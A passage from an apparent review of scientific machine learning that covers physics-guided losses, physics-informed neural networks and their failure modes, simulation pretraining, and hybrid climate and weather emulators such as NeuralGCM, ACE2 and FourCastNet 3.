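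The later paper *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the numbered bins but described each planet's position relative to its star and trained the network to predict how its internal values would change over time. After fine-tuning, the average cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect. That is still far from Newton's law, since a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57°. The result comes from a single pretraining run, and Christou and colleagues say the relationship between mass and the size of the force still needs testing.

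### Finding equations with some physics supplied

Equation-finding has worked better when researchers supply more of the physics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Lemos and colleagues trained a network on orbital data and used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues note that the design explicitly imposed Newton's laws of motion. These laws connect force with acceleration and require two bodies to pull on each other equally, which left the question of how the force depends on mass and distance.

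Internò and colleagues also supplied constraints when they applied their method to simulated gases, allowing only basic arithmetic and heavily penalising formulas with inconsistent units. They recovered $E\approx1.48P$ for the relation between energy density and pressure, close to the true $E=1.5P$, from a network that predicted turbulent gas fairly well. The same procedure returned $E\approx0.35-0.06/(P+0.2)$ for a supernova, which the networks predicted poorly. The supernova formula is short enough to look like a law, but the search returns a formula whether or not the network has learned any physics.

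Familiar physics can also keep a model from noticing something new. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds with unusual laws. In one two-dimensional world, a model correctly found that gravity was proportional to $1/r$ and justified this with a textbook argument, but it missed a second force that pushed everything steadily north.

### Whether a short formula is enough

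Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, object that researchers often treat a short formula as if it were an explanation. Of the 16 papers on finding equations that they classified, all associated interpretability with short formulas and only two with physical mechanism. Their example is

$$u=\lambda_1F-\lambda_2F^2.$$

If $F$ is the force on the end of a beam and $u$ is how far it bends, an engineer can recognise an elastic response and a stiffening effect in the formula because they already know mechanics. The formula is just as short when $F$ is hours of study and $u$ is a test result, but its terms no longer have an obvious meaning.

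They propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model derived that way. Kepler's third law shows the difference. It says that the square of a planet's orbital period $T$ is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size $a$, but Kepler could not say why. For a circular orbit, setting the gravitational pull equal to the force needed to keep the planet on its circle gives

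$$T^2=\frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the mass of the sun. The constant in Kepler's law now has a meaning, so astronomers can apply the same formula to Jupiter's moons by using Jupiter's mass, or use the moons to weigh Jupiter.

This is a good account of understanding but too strict a test of discovery. Rowan and Doostan accept that under their definition new basic principles are not interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. Newton's law of gravitation would have failed this test in his own time, when Christiaan Huygens called the idea of gravitational attraction absurd. Rowan and Doostan still see value in short formulas that nobody understands yet, because someone may later derive them, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. There is little hope of deriving a formula with millions of weights.

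### Treating the model as a source of hypotheses

A black-box model can contribute to science without being interpretable if researchers treat what they find in it as a hypothesis. Internò and colleagues do this by testing each of their formulas by itself on simulations whose parameters were not in the network's training data. This is a much better test than checking whether the formula matches the network, though it can only show that the formula describes the simulator.

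Researchers can run such tests without understanding the network. For example, others were able to check the idea about stress that DeVries and colleagues drew from their aftershock network, and it did not hold up so well.

Researchers have to test the hypothesis on different evidence from the evidence that suggested it. In the lake example, another importance score from the same data could not separate sunlight from solar power, but data from a day when the solar farm was switched off could. Researchers also need to correct for the number of hypotheses they tried, including any that came from other saliency maps.

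## Teaching physics through training

Knowledge-guided machine learning uses scientific knowledge together with data to build or train a model. Two of its methods change how a network learns but not its structure. Developers can add a penalty to the loss for predictions that break a physical law, or train the network on simulations from a process-based model. Both methods have made models more accurate in some tests. But a penalty does not guarantee that predictions will obey the law, and a network that learns from simulations also learns their errors.

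### A penalty for breaking a law

An ordinary loss compares predictions with measurements. A developer can add a second term for how badly the predictions violate a law:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}V_j(f_\theta).$$

The violation $V_j$ is zero where the predictions obey the law and grows as they depart from it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much violations count compared with ordinary errors. This is a soft constraint, because it discourages violations without making them impossible. The second sum contains no measured values $y$, so it can cover any case for which the inputs are known. For a lake, that means every day and depth, even if only a few have temperature measurements.

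Karpatne and colleagues used such a penalty in their physics-guided neural network for lake temperature. The network also receives the General Lake Model's temperature prediction as an input, along with the weather, the depth and the day of the year. It can copy that prediction where it is right and learn to correct it where it is consistently too warm.

The penalty applies the rule that water should not be denser than the water below it. It converts the predicted temperatures into densities $\hat\rho$ and compares each depth $d_i$ with the next one down:

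$$V=\max\big(0,\;\hat\rho(d_i)-\hat\rho(d_{i+1})\big).$$

The impossible profile described earlier, with water at 998.23 kg per cubic metre lying above water at 998.17, has a violation of 0.06. For Mille Lacs, the researchers averaged the penalty over about 300,000 combinations of day and depth, a hundred times as many as the temperature measurements they trained on. The table shows test errors for Mille Lacs and for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The networks' errors are averages over 50 training runs.

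| Model | Error, Mille Lacs (°C) | Days with denser water on top, Mille Lacs | Error, Mendota (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Lake Model | 1.69 | almost none | 2.77 |
| Network | 1.18 | 73% | 2.07 |
| Network with the lake model's output as an input | below 1.18 | 72% | 1.93 |
| The same network with the density penalty | 0.73 | almost none | 1.79 |

The penalty removed nearly all the inversions and reduced the error. It also helped when data were scarcer. With fewer than 1,500 measurements from Mille Lacs, the plain network was less accurate than the General Lake Model. The network with the penalty was the most accurate model at 1,250 and 1,500 measurements. At 800, the penalty no longer improved accuracy, but the predictions still satisfied the density rule.

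These results do not show that the rule would hold in new conditions. The researchers counted inversions on the same days and depths that the penalty had covered during training. The accuracy test did not involve a warmer future either, because its measurements came from the middle of the record, between the training years. A stricter test would count inversions in a heatwave excluded from both terms of the loss.

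### Choosing the weight and the law

Suppose faulty sensors make the upper water look denser than the lower water by an amount $\delta$, and a model can predict any density difference $D$. With a squared penalty, training minimises

$$(D-\delta)^2+\lambda D^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{1+\lambda}.$$

A weight of 9 removes 90% of the violation, and no finite weight removes all of it. The lake network's penalty grows in direct proportion to the violation. In this simple case it gives $D=\delta-\lambda/2$, which reaches zero once $\lambda$ is at least $2\delta$, so a large enough weight can eliminate the violation at the points where the penalty applies.

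If the weight is very large, the network could learn to avoid the penalty even if its predictions were inaccurate. For example, it could predict the same temperature at every depth all year, which never breaks the density rule. Karpatne and colleagues did not tune the weight but set it with a formula based on the spread of the squared temperatures and of the densities. Other developers may have to try several values, and the most accurate one may not also give the best consistency.

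The law can also be wrong for a particular lake. The density formula applies to fresh water. In a lake with salty water at the bottom, warm water can stay under cooler water because the salt makes it denser. The penalty would push the network away from this true profile, and at depths without sensors there would be no measurements to correct the error.

### Physics-informed neural networks

A penalty can contain an entire differential equation. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced networks that take a place $x$ and a time $t$ as inputs and output the solution of an equation there. A simple example is the convection equation, which describes something like a patch of dye that a current carries along at speed $\beta$:

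$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0.$$

If $\hat u$ is the network's output for the amount of dye, the residual is

$$r(x,t)=\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial x}.$$

It is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute these derivatives. The loss is then

$$L=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(\hat u(x_i,0)-u_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}r(x_j,t_j)^2,$$

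plus a similar term for the edges of the region. The $u_i$ are the known amounts of dye at the start. The $N_f$ points where training checks the equation, called collocation points, need no measurements.

Raissi and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation, in which a smooth wave steepens until it is almost a jump. With 100 known values from the starting time and the edges, and 10,000 collocation points, the network's solution had a relative error of 0.067%. Other settings gave erratic results. With 40 known values, the error was about 1% with 7,000 collocation points but 46% with 8,000. Raissi and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees that training will find the best solution.

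Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* that the method can fail even on the convection equation. They started with the wave $\sin x$, for which the exact solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$. The networks solved the equation well at low speeds $\beta$ but not at higher ones. The table compares direct training with training that starts at a low speed and raises it in stages.

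| Speed $\beta$ | Relative error, direct training | Relative error, speed raised in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The networks had similar trouble with an equation for a substance that spreads and multiplies. When trained on the whole time span, they had errors between 51% and 96%. When the researchers divided the time span into short steps and used the end of each step as the start of the next, the errors fell to 1.2–2.4%. Each comparison used the same network design, so the network could represent the solution, and the difficulty was in training it to find that solution.

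### Why the optimisation fails

A small calculation shows how the loss can mislead the training program. Take $\beta=30$ and a time span of one unit, and compare two imperfect solutions. One is almost exactly right, with a small ripple added:

$$\hat u=\sin(x-30t)+0.01\sin(5x).$$

Its residual is $1.5\cos(5x)$, with a mean square of 1.125. The other solution starts correctly but fades away to nothing:

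$$\hat u=(1-t)\sin(x-30t).$$

The second solution's residual is $-\sin(x-30t)$, with a mean square of 0.5. The first solution has more than twice that loss, even though it is wrong by about 1% and the second by about 58%. At $\beta=1$ the ripple would add only about 0.001 to the loss, so the high speed causes the problem.

Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Some changes to the solution alter the loss enormously and others barely at all, so a program that follows the slope of the loss approaches the right answer slowly. Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimate that for convection this imbalance grows roughly as $(\beta N)^2$, where $N$ is the number of grid points. Changing the penalty's weight did not solve the problem, because a larger weight made the loss harder to minimise, while a smaller one made it easier but allowed solutions that violated the equation.

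Researchers thought that training was getting stuck in a poor local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the loss. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to rounding instead. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Late in training, improvements in the loss can become too small to register at this precision, and the standard optimiser for these networks then stops as if training were complete.

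Xu and colleagues tested this by switching a network that had failed on the convection equation to 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, and continuing the training. The loss fell slightly further and the error dropped steeply, whereas a network trapped in a local minimum would have had to increase its loss before it could improve. Training in 32-bit arithmetic failed from all 2,000 random starting points they tried. With 64-bit arithmetic, ordinary physics-informed networks solved all four standard test equations they tried.

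This corrects part of the earlier diagnosis, but the two accounts are mostly compatible. In an ill-conditioned problem, large errors in the solution can correspond to tiny differences in the loss, and a computer needs more digits to detect those differences. Even with the fix, users still may not be able to tell from the loss whether training has succeeded. In 32-bit arithmetic, the convection network finished with a loss of about 0.013 and an error of 69%. Tests on four equations also don't show that extra digits would be enough for a turbulent flow or for noisy measurements. When these networks do find the right solution, a standard solver may find it faster.

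### Simulations before observations

A process-based model can simulate as many days as a developer wants, including summers hotter than any on record. The developer can pretrain a network to reproduce these simulations, then continue training it on real measurements.

Suppose a lake's warming depends on sunlight $S$ and air temperature $A$ as $T=pS+qA$, and that $S$ and $A$ were equal on every day with a measurement. The measurements then determine only the sum $p+q$, say 1. If a model starts with both coefficients at zero, gradient descent raises them equally until $p=0.5$ and $q=0.5$. If the model is first pretrained on simulations in which sunlight and air temperature vary separately, it might start with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.1$. Training on the measurements then adds 0.05 to each, giving $p=0.85$ and $q=0.15$.

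Both models fit the measurements perfectly, but they make different predictions for a cold, sunny day. The pretrained model's prediction there depends on the gap between $p$ and $q$, which comes entirely from the simulations. Accurate simulations therefore give the model information that the measurements lack, but the measurements cannot correct the gap if the simulations get it wrong.

*Process-Guided Deep Learning Predictions of Lake Water Temperature* (Read, Jia and colleagues, 2019) combined pretraining with a penalty for violating conservation of energy. The penalty compares the change in a lake's heat with the heat flowing in and out. For example, warming a 10 m column of water by 1 °C in a day takes about 480 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so predicting that much warming under a cloudy sky should incur a large penalty.

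They tested the model with little training data and in conditions outside the range of that data. On two lakes studied in detail, it was more accurate than both a plain network and a process-based model, but only when the pretraining simulations covered more varied conditions than the measurements did. Simulations of conditions already in the measurements seem to add little. Across 68 lakes, the guided model's median error was 1.65 °C, compared with 1.78 °C for the plain network and 2.03 °C for the process-based model. In a few lakes, one of the other two models did better.

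The guided model's improvement over the plain network is modest, about 7%. The model had both the energy penalty and pretraining, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Simulating climates that nobody has observed

There are no measurements of a much warmer Earth, so emulators of future climate have to rely on simulations alone. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained one such emulator, *ACE2-SOM*, on 40 years of SHiELD simulations at each of three carbon dioxide levels.

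In the test at three times the present level, land warmed more than the ocean, as it should, and the emulator's map of warming typically differed from SHiELD's by less than 0.6 °C. The emulator's error was 25% smaller than that of a coarser version of SHiELD that used about 25 times as much energy to run. Zhang and Merlis had found in their ocean-warming test that ACE2-ERA5 lacks this extra warming over land, and they cite ACE2-SOM as evidence that training on several climates restores it.

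However, the test was easier than theirs. In the test climate, as in all of ACE2-SOM's training climates, a higher carbon dioxide level came with a warmer ocean. So the emulator could have linked warm land directly to the carbon dioxide level, without learning how a warmer ocean heats the land.

An experiment in the same paper shows that the emulator did learn at least one false link of this kind. The team held the atmosphere and the surface fixed and changed only the carbon dioxide level. The heat that the surface radiates upwards depends on the surface's temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but the emulator predicted a change. The main copy of the emulator was nearly right about the effect on sunlight reflected to space, but apparently by luck. The effect varied between copies trained from different random starts, which is a sign of underspecification.

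The later emulator from Clark and colleagues, trained partly on the simulations with random carbon dioxide, provides stronger evidence because it correctly predicted land warming in a test that directly warmed only the ocean. It also came close to conserving energy after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, even in a version with no rule enforcing conservation. Simulated data can therefore teach a model something close to a conservation law if the simulations separate the relevant causes.

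### Errors that come with the simulations

An emulator trained only on simulations cannot detect errors in them. SHiELD's atmosphere gains about 1.13 watts per square metre from no identifiable source, and the developers included this heating in the emulator's energy budget to match SHiELD. For comparison, doubling carbon dioxide initially traps roughly 4 watts per square metre. The unexplained heating is about the same at every carbon dioxide level, so it should mostly cancel when researchers compare two climates, but an error in how clouds respond to warming would not.

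An emulator can also lose something that its source model got right. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, compared emulators with the models they had learned from. The emulators matched the models' temperature extremes but not their land memory, the tendency of conditions over land to persist. A user who checked only the extremes would have missed this.

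Real measurements can correct some inherited errors, as they did in the lake models, but only for the conditions the measurements cover. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a fully learned model can reproduce the observed climate more accurately than physics-based models and still respond plausibly to conditions that only simulations can supply.

### Emulators and confirmation bias

Hogg and Villar argue that emulators can bias a field towards what its scientists already believe, even if the emulators' errors have no preferred direction. They imagine two cosmology experiments that both use an emulator because full simulations would cost too much. Experiment A finds what everyone expected, while experiment B finds something very surprising about the masses of neutrinos, which might be real or come from a small flaw in the emulator. Scientists can afford to repeat only one analysis with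 full simulations, and they will naturally choose B.

Suppose a field runs 100 studies, and in 20 of them nature departs from expectations. The emulator gives the wrong answer in one study out of five, whatever the truth is. It therefore hides four of the 20 real surprises and creates 16 false ones among the other 80 studies. Scientists repeat every surprising result with full simulations, which corrects the 16 false ones. They don't repeat results that look normal, so four wrong results remain, all of which agree with what scientists expected.

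Hogg and Villar answer the objection that full simulations also take a lot of computing time, so scientists who use them also tend to recheck only surprising results. First, an emulator makes the original analysis much faster, so checking it takes far longer relative to the analysis itself. ACE2-SOM, for instance, can simulate 1,000 years in about 16 hours, while SHiELD would need almost three months. Second, an emulator doesn't compute exactly what the simulation does, so checking matters more than it does with a full simulation.

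They see no simple fix. Repeating every analysis with the full simulation would make the emulator pointless, and a limited set of tests cannot cover all the conditions a simulation might start from. This seems too pessimistic for fields where scientists can rerun the full simulation a few times. Scientists could choose some results at random, including unsurprising ones, and repeat those. This would not find every error, but it would show how often the emulator changes a conclusion and whether the uncorrected errors favour the expected answer. However, it would miss any error the emulator shares with its simulator, because it only compares the two.

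## Building physical laws into the model

A penalty only discourages a network from breaking a physical law. Developers can also build a model so that certain errors cannot happen. They can calculate some outputs from the law, rewrite the inputs to stay within the training range, or solve physical equations for part of the problem and let a network learn the rest.

### Conservation layers

Suppose a modeller divides a column of air into three layers and trains a network to predict how a day of storms changes the water in each. If winds carry no water in or out, the changes must add up to evaporation $E$ minus rain $P$:

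$$\Delta w_{\text{top}}+\Delta w_{\text{middle}}+\Delta w_{\text{bottom}}=E-P.$$

Evaporation is an input, say 4 mm. The network predicts 10 mm of rain, a loss of 1 mm of water from the top layer and a loss of 3 mm from the middle. It makes no prediction for the bottom layer. A fixed final step, called a conservation layer, calculates that from the budget:

$$\Delta w_{\text{bottom}}=4-10+1+3=-2\text{ mm}.$$

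This is a hard constraint because the budget balances whatever the network predicts, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the middle layer really lost 4 mm and the bottom layer 1 mm, the model is off by 1 mm in each layer, but the errors cancel and the total is right. The total can be wrong too. If the network had predicted 13 mm of rain, the conservation layer would have taken another 3 mm from the bottom layer and the budget would still have balanced.

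Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, used this method in a network that imitates convection and radiation on a simulated ocean-covered planet. They wanted it to conserve energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation, because the energy a climate model wrongly creates can exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The network predicts 214 quantities. Four conservation layers then calculate four more: the sunlight and infrared radiation at the surface, and the moistening and heating of the lowest air. The loss covers all 218, so training also accounts for errors in the calculated ones.

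The constrained network satisfied the four laws almost to rounding error. Its mean squared error was slightly higher than the best unconstrained network's, but within 3% of it. With penalties instead of conservation layers, the team had to trade accuracy against conservation.

The constraint made one combined quantity in the energy budget more accurate, but not the separate heating and moistening terms that make it up. The calculated outputs also had unusually large errors. When the team calculated the heating at a different height, the extra error moved to that height, which makes sense because a value calculated from many predictions accumulates their errors. Giving the calculated outputs more weight in the loss removed the extra error.

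Building conservation laws into the network did not make it reliable in a warmer climate, because a network that was never trained on such warm, humid air can put heat in the wrong place and still conserve energy.

### Inputs that stay within the training range

Near the surface, a kilogram of air can hold about 20 g of water vapour at 25 °C and 25 g at 29 °C. If the warmest air in the training data is at 25 °C, the data contain no humidity above about 20 g/kg. Air at 29 °C that is 90% saturated contains about 22.5 g/kg, which is outside that range. But the training data include plenty of air at 90% relative humidity, so a network that takes relative humidity as its input still receives a value within its training range.

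In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) rewrote three inputs in this way. They replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with buoyancy, which measures how strongly air lifted from near the surface would tend to keep rising at each height. The third input was the heat that evaporation carries into the air. Over the sea, this is roughly proportional to the wind speed times the dryness of the air, so they divided it by the dryness to get a quantity that depends mainly on wind and changes little with warming. This division works less well over land, where the soil may have no water to evaporate.

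They trained networks to predict heating and moistening by small-scale processes in simulated climates 4 °C colder than a reference climate, then tested them in climates 4 °C warmer than the reference. They also tried the reverse, and transfers between an ocean-covered planet and one with continents. The table shows mean squared errors in W²/m⁴. The last column shows the errors after adding standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

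| Trained on | Tested on | Linear regression, original inputs | Network, original inputs | Network, rewritten inputs | Rewritten inputs and overfitting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Same climate | 288 | 172 | 169 | 198 |
| Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 759 | 2,167 | 422 | 483 |
| Cold planet with continents | Warm planet with continents | 508 | 709 | 292 | 346 |
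| Cold ocean planet | Cold planet with continents | 242 | 1,098 | 297 | 224 |
| Warm ocean planet | Warm planet with continents | 507 | 1,354 | 1,241 | 567 |
| Cold planet with continents | Cold ocean planet | 299 | 247 | 312 | 229 |

In the cold climate, the two kinds of input gave almost the same error, so an ordinary test could not have shown which network would stay accurate after 8 °C of warming. The network with the original inputs did much worse than linear regression in the warm climate, and its error there grew as training in the cold climate continued. The network with rewritten inputs had an error close to the 362 that an ordinary network reached when trained in the warm climate. In the tropics, most of the improvement came from relative humidity alone.

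The method transferred less well between planets. For the warm climate, rewriting the inputs barely helped a network trained on the ocean planet handle continents, and linear regression did best. In the transfer from the cold planet with continents to the ocean planet, rewriting the inputs increased the error. Mountains and dry soil create new conditions that have little to do with temperature, and the three changes to the inputs do not address them.

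Rewritten inputs also helped when the team trained on cold and warm climates together, lowering errors in about 95% of comparisons. All these tests used stored simulations, so they do not show how the network would behave inside a running climate model, where its errors change the inputs it receives next.

### How NeuralGCM works

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, introduced Google's hybrid model NeuralGCM. It computes the rate of change of the atmosphere's state $x$ as a sum of two parts:

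$$\frac{dx}{dt}=D(x)+N_\theta(x).$$

The first part, $D$, is an equation solver of the kind found in conventional models. It calculates how pressure differences, gravity and the Earth's rotation move air, heat and water. The second part, $N_\theta$, is a neural network that stands in for everything the solver leaves out, including clouds, radiation, rain and turbulence. The network works on one vertical column of air at a time and uses the same weights for every column. Its inputs include the state of the column, how that state varies towards neighbouring columns, the incoming sunlight, and the sea temperature and ice below.

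In most earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into a climate model. The network had learned from correct states of the atmosphere, but in use it received states that its own errors had altered. NeuralGCM's solver is differentiable, meaning the training program can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would alter a forecast several days later. Training therefore runs the solver and the network together and compares the resulting forecast with ERA5. It starts with six-hour forecasts and gradually extends them to five days.

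Training on five-day forecasts can catch errors that look small after one step, but it may miss errors that build up over years. Suppose a disturbance should shrink by 1% in each half-hour step, but a badly trained network makes it grow by 1%. After one step, the error is only 2% of the disturbance. After five days, the disturbance is 11 times its original size when it should have shrunk to an eleventh, so training on five-day forecasts would expose the problem. If the disturbance should shrink by 0.01% per step but grows by 0.01% instead, it is only about 5% too large after five days, but about 1,000 times too large after two years.

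NeuralGCM's ensemble forecasts had lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for almost all variables and lead times up to 15 days. In a simulation of about a year, the model produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5.

### Instability and missing circulation patterns

Long simulations are less reliable. Kochkov and colleagues ran one version for two years from 37 starting dates, and 35 runs finished. With a coarser version, only 22 of 37 runs lasted 40 years. Those 22 reproduced the historical warming and had smaller temperature biases than 22 physics-based models. But the comparison leaves out the 15 runs that failed, and it judges the model against ERA5, the same data used to train it.

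The model also doesn't automatically conserve air. Surface pressure measures the weight of the air above, so a steady rise in its global average means the model is creating air. In their tests of NeuralGCM, Chen and colleagues followed its documentation and held this average fixed to make the runs more stable. The equations in one part of a hybrid model cannot guarantee conservation if another part can add or remove the conserved quantity.

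In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of breakdown to the model's learned part. Their first runs with a version of NeuralGCM that includes random variation failed after about four months, when winds high in the atmosphere converged or spread apart too fast. The network was amplifying these disturbances, so the team, working with AI agents, halved the six columns of weights that adjust the wind on the top three levels.

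Six runs with this edit and a fixed average pressure stayed within broad climate limits for 20 years, while none of six unedited runs did so for more than four years. The edit's location and size both mattered. Setting the same weights to zero made the winds too strong, and random changes of the same size did not prevent the instability. One edited run developed a persistently cold vortex over the North Pole.

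Some circulation patterns are missing or distorted even in stable runs. High above the equator, the wind alternates between easterly and westerly in a cycle of a little over two years. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) reports that neither NeuralGCM nor ACE2 fully reproduces this cycle, and that both reproduce slow shifts in the southern hemisphere's westerly winds poorly. It suggests that training on short forecasts may be part of the reason. The physics-based models in the comparison did not fully reproduce the equatorial cycle either. In the North Pacific, Chen and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's winter storms were 50–63% too large or too intense after three days. They trace this to an exaggerated contrast in the upper-level flow that steers and strengthens the storms.

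The version of NeuralGCM that wrongly cooled the stratosphere in the ocean-warming tests has no input for carbon dioxide, so researchers can't use it to test the gas's direct effect. In their 2026 review, Beucler and colleagues say that a climate model needs to take influences like this as explicit inputs that researchers can vary independently.

### Falling back on conventional physics

A hybrid can also keep the conventional formula for a process and use it when the network is likely to be wrong. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues did this for convection in the climate model ICON in *Beyond the Training Data* (2025). They trained a network on simulations from a different climate model, which runs a small storm simulation inside each grid cell. The network predicts the effects of convection and the size of its own error.

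The program ranks each predicted error against those from a validation set. In the version they studied most closely, it uses only the network if the predicted error falls in the lowest 10%, and only ICON's conventional scheme if it is above the 60th percentile. In between, the network's share $\lambda$ falls steadily with the percentile $q$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{q-10}{50}.$$

At the 35th percentile, half of the output comes from the network and half from the conventional scheme. The network's confidence was lowest in the humid tropics and over high mountains.

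In one-year runs, the typical error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.49 mm a day with the conventional scheme, 0.60 with the network alone and 0.39 with the mixture. The mixture also nearly conserved energy, while the network alone created imbalances of up to 50 watts per square metre in some conditions.

The rainfall comparison favours the mixture, however, because Heuer and colleagues picked this version from many for having the smallest error on the same rainfall measure. The mixture's network was also trained with a penalty for breaking conservation laws, unlike the network that ran alone. The improvement therefore cannot be credited solely to the fallback.

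The network's average share in ICON was 67%, but it would have been 35% if ICON had produced the same range of predicted errors as the validation data. The network's confidence estimates were therefore higher in an unfamiliar climate model than in the one it had learned from. ICON may produce more of the easy cases, but the network may also be failing to detect unfamiliar ones. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate program for detecting new conditions might be more reliable.

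In a warmer climate, the model would probably rely more on the conventional scheme. That would reduce the risk of bad extrapolation, but the two schemes have different biases, so some of the simulated climate change could come from switching between them.

After the team added random noise to the inputs during training, both the mixture and the network alone ran stably for 20 years, so the fallback was not necessary for stability. It did not save time either, because adding the network made ICON about twice as slow.

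Another ICON project replaced the formulas for cloud droplets, ice and rain with a neural network trained on much finer simulations. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports that the model ran stably for ten simulated years, but with no systematic improvement over the conventional formulas. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) connects a learned atmosphere model to an ocean model that solves physical equations. Its 70-year simulations are among the first of that length to use this combination.

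Schmidt wrote in November 2026 that hybrid climate models were still mostly experimental and, as far as he could tell, advancing more slowly than expected. One reason is that old Fortran programs are hard to connect to networks written in Python. Another is that learned components crash or give nonsensical results more often than conventional ones. NeuralGCM has a newly written solver, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

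### Adding a physical correction after training

Researchers can also correct a black-box model without retraining it. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with the weather model FourCastNet 3, which usually breaks down within a year if it keeps running on its own output.

The HADRIAN method uses hydrostatic balance. A forecast gives two values for the thickness of each layer of air. One is the difference between the predicted heights of the layer's upper and lower pressure surfaces, and the other follows from the layer's predicted temperature and humidity. FourCastNet 3 predicts these quantities separately, so the two thicknesses can disagree.

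In 20 uncorrected runs, the global mismatch exceeded every value in daily ERA5 data from 2000–2015 at least 58 days before the run failed. At that point, the average temperature near the surface was usually still almost right. The mismatch was greatest in the tropics between 100 and 50 hPa, roughly 16 to 20 km up, where it averaged the equivalent of a 3.9 °C temperature error, or about 80 m of thickness. Earlier checks found AI forecasts close to hydrostatic balance, but they covered lower air over only ten days.

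Once the mismatch passes a threshold, HADRIAN starts correcting every forecast before the model uses it as the next input. At each step, it moves the predicted upper-air heights up to a tenth of the way towards balance. It also limits the tropical wind in the stratosphere and the near-surface temperature when they leave a permitted range.

All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, and all 40 matching uncorrected runs failed. The team had found the warning sign in runs from 2021, but half of these runs started in 2023, so the result does not depend only on the cases that inspired the method. The corrected runs also kept 93–97% of the variability in ERA5's storm tracks, so the correction did not work by smoothing the weather away. They were too cold on average, by 0.14 °C for the 2021 starts and 0.44 °C for the 2023 starts.

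The method succeeded with FourCastNet 3 but has not worked as well on every other model. Wang and colleagues adapted it to five others and tested each in a single run. It improved GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and AIFS in some respects but did not stabilise FuXi.

The corrected model is also not yet a climate model. FourCastNet 3 does not take sea temperature as an input, so it cannot respond to a warmer ocean. The limits on wind and temperature come from statistics rather than physical laws. Someone would have to change them before simulating a much warmer climate, because the program would otherwise treat the warming as an error.

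### When the imposed law is wrong

A law can be a good approximation at one scale and wrong at another. Hydrostatic balance holds closely in weather models with grid cells tens of kilometres wide. Inside a thunderstorm, air accelerates upwards because the forces on it do not balance. Imposing hydrostatic balance on a model with 1 km cells would therefore suppress real storms.

A true law can also conflict with the training data. Heuer and colleagues penalised their network for changing the total energy or water in a column of air. ICON's conventional convection scheme conserves these totals, but the training data do not, because they include exchanges with the land surface and other processes. The network explained about 89% of the variation in test data at moderate penalties, but only 63% at the heaviest. Conservation may still be the right choice for ICON, because other parts of the model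 handle those exchanges. A developer who judged the network only by its test score would have rejected the heavily constrained versions, yet one of them predicted atmospheric moisture much better than the conventional scheme when it ran inside ICON.

In a hybrid, a flexible network can hide a false law. Suppose a lake loses 20 watts per square metre for each degree that its water is warmer than the air. A hybrid model calculates the loss as

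$$kD+N(D),$$

where $D$ is the temperature difference, $k$ is a physical coefficient and $N$ is a network. The correct choice, $k=20$ and $N=0$, fits the data perfectly. So does $k=-5$ with $N=25D$, although its physical part now has warm water gaining heat from cold air. A researcher who read $k$ as a property of the lake would make a false discovery, and the model's accuracy would give no warning.

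Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, call the use of a wrong law "physics-misinformed machine learning". Their remedy is to restrict the learned part of the model so that it cannot imitate the physical part. They tested this on a simulated pendulum, using an equation accurate only for small swings. With a moderate driving force, the learned part reduced the error on new data from 12.5% to 6.3%. With a strong force, the equation no longer applied, and the error stayed near 90% with or without the learned part. They regard this failure as a good result because it reveals that the equation is wrong. Someone who only wanted to predict the pendulum's position would prefer a more flexible model.

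Building physical structure into a model can also exclude real effects. NeuralGCM's network works on single columns of air, so it has only limited information about the surrounding air. River models that conserve water by design have a similar weakness, because their rainfall data are often incomplete and they cannot account for water that the measurements missed.

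## Whether built-in physics improves river-flow prediction

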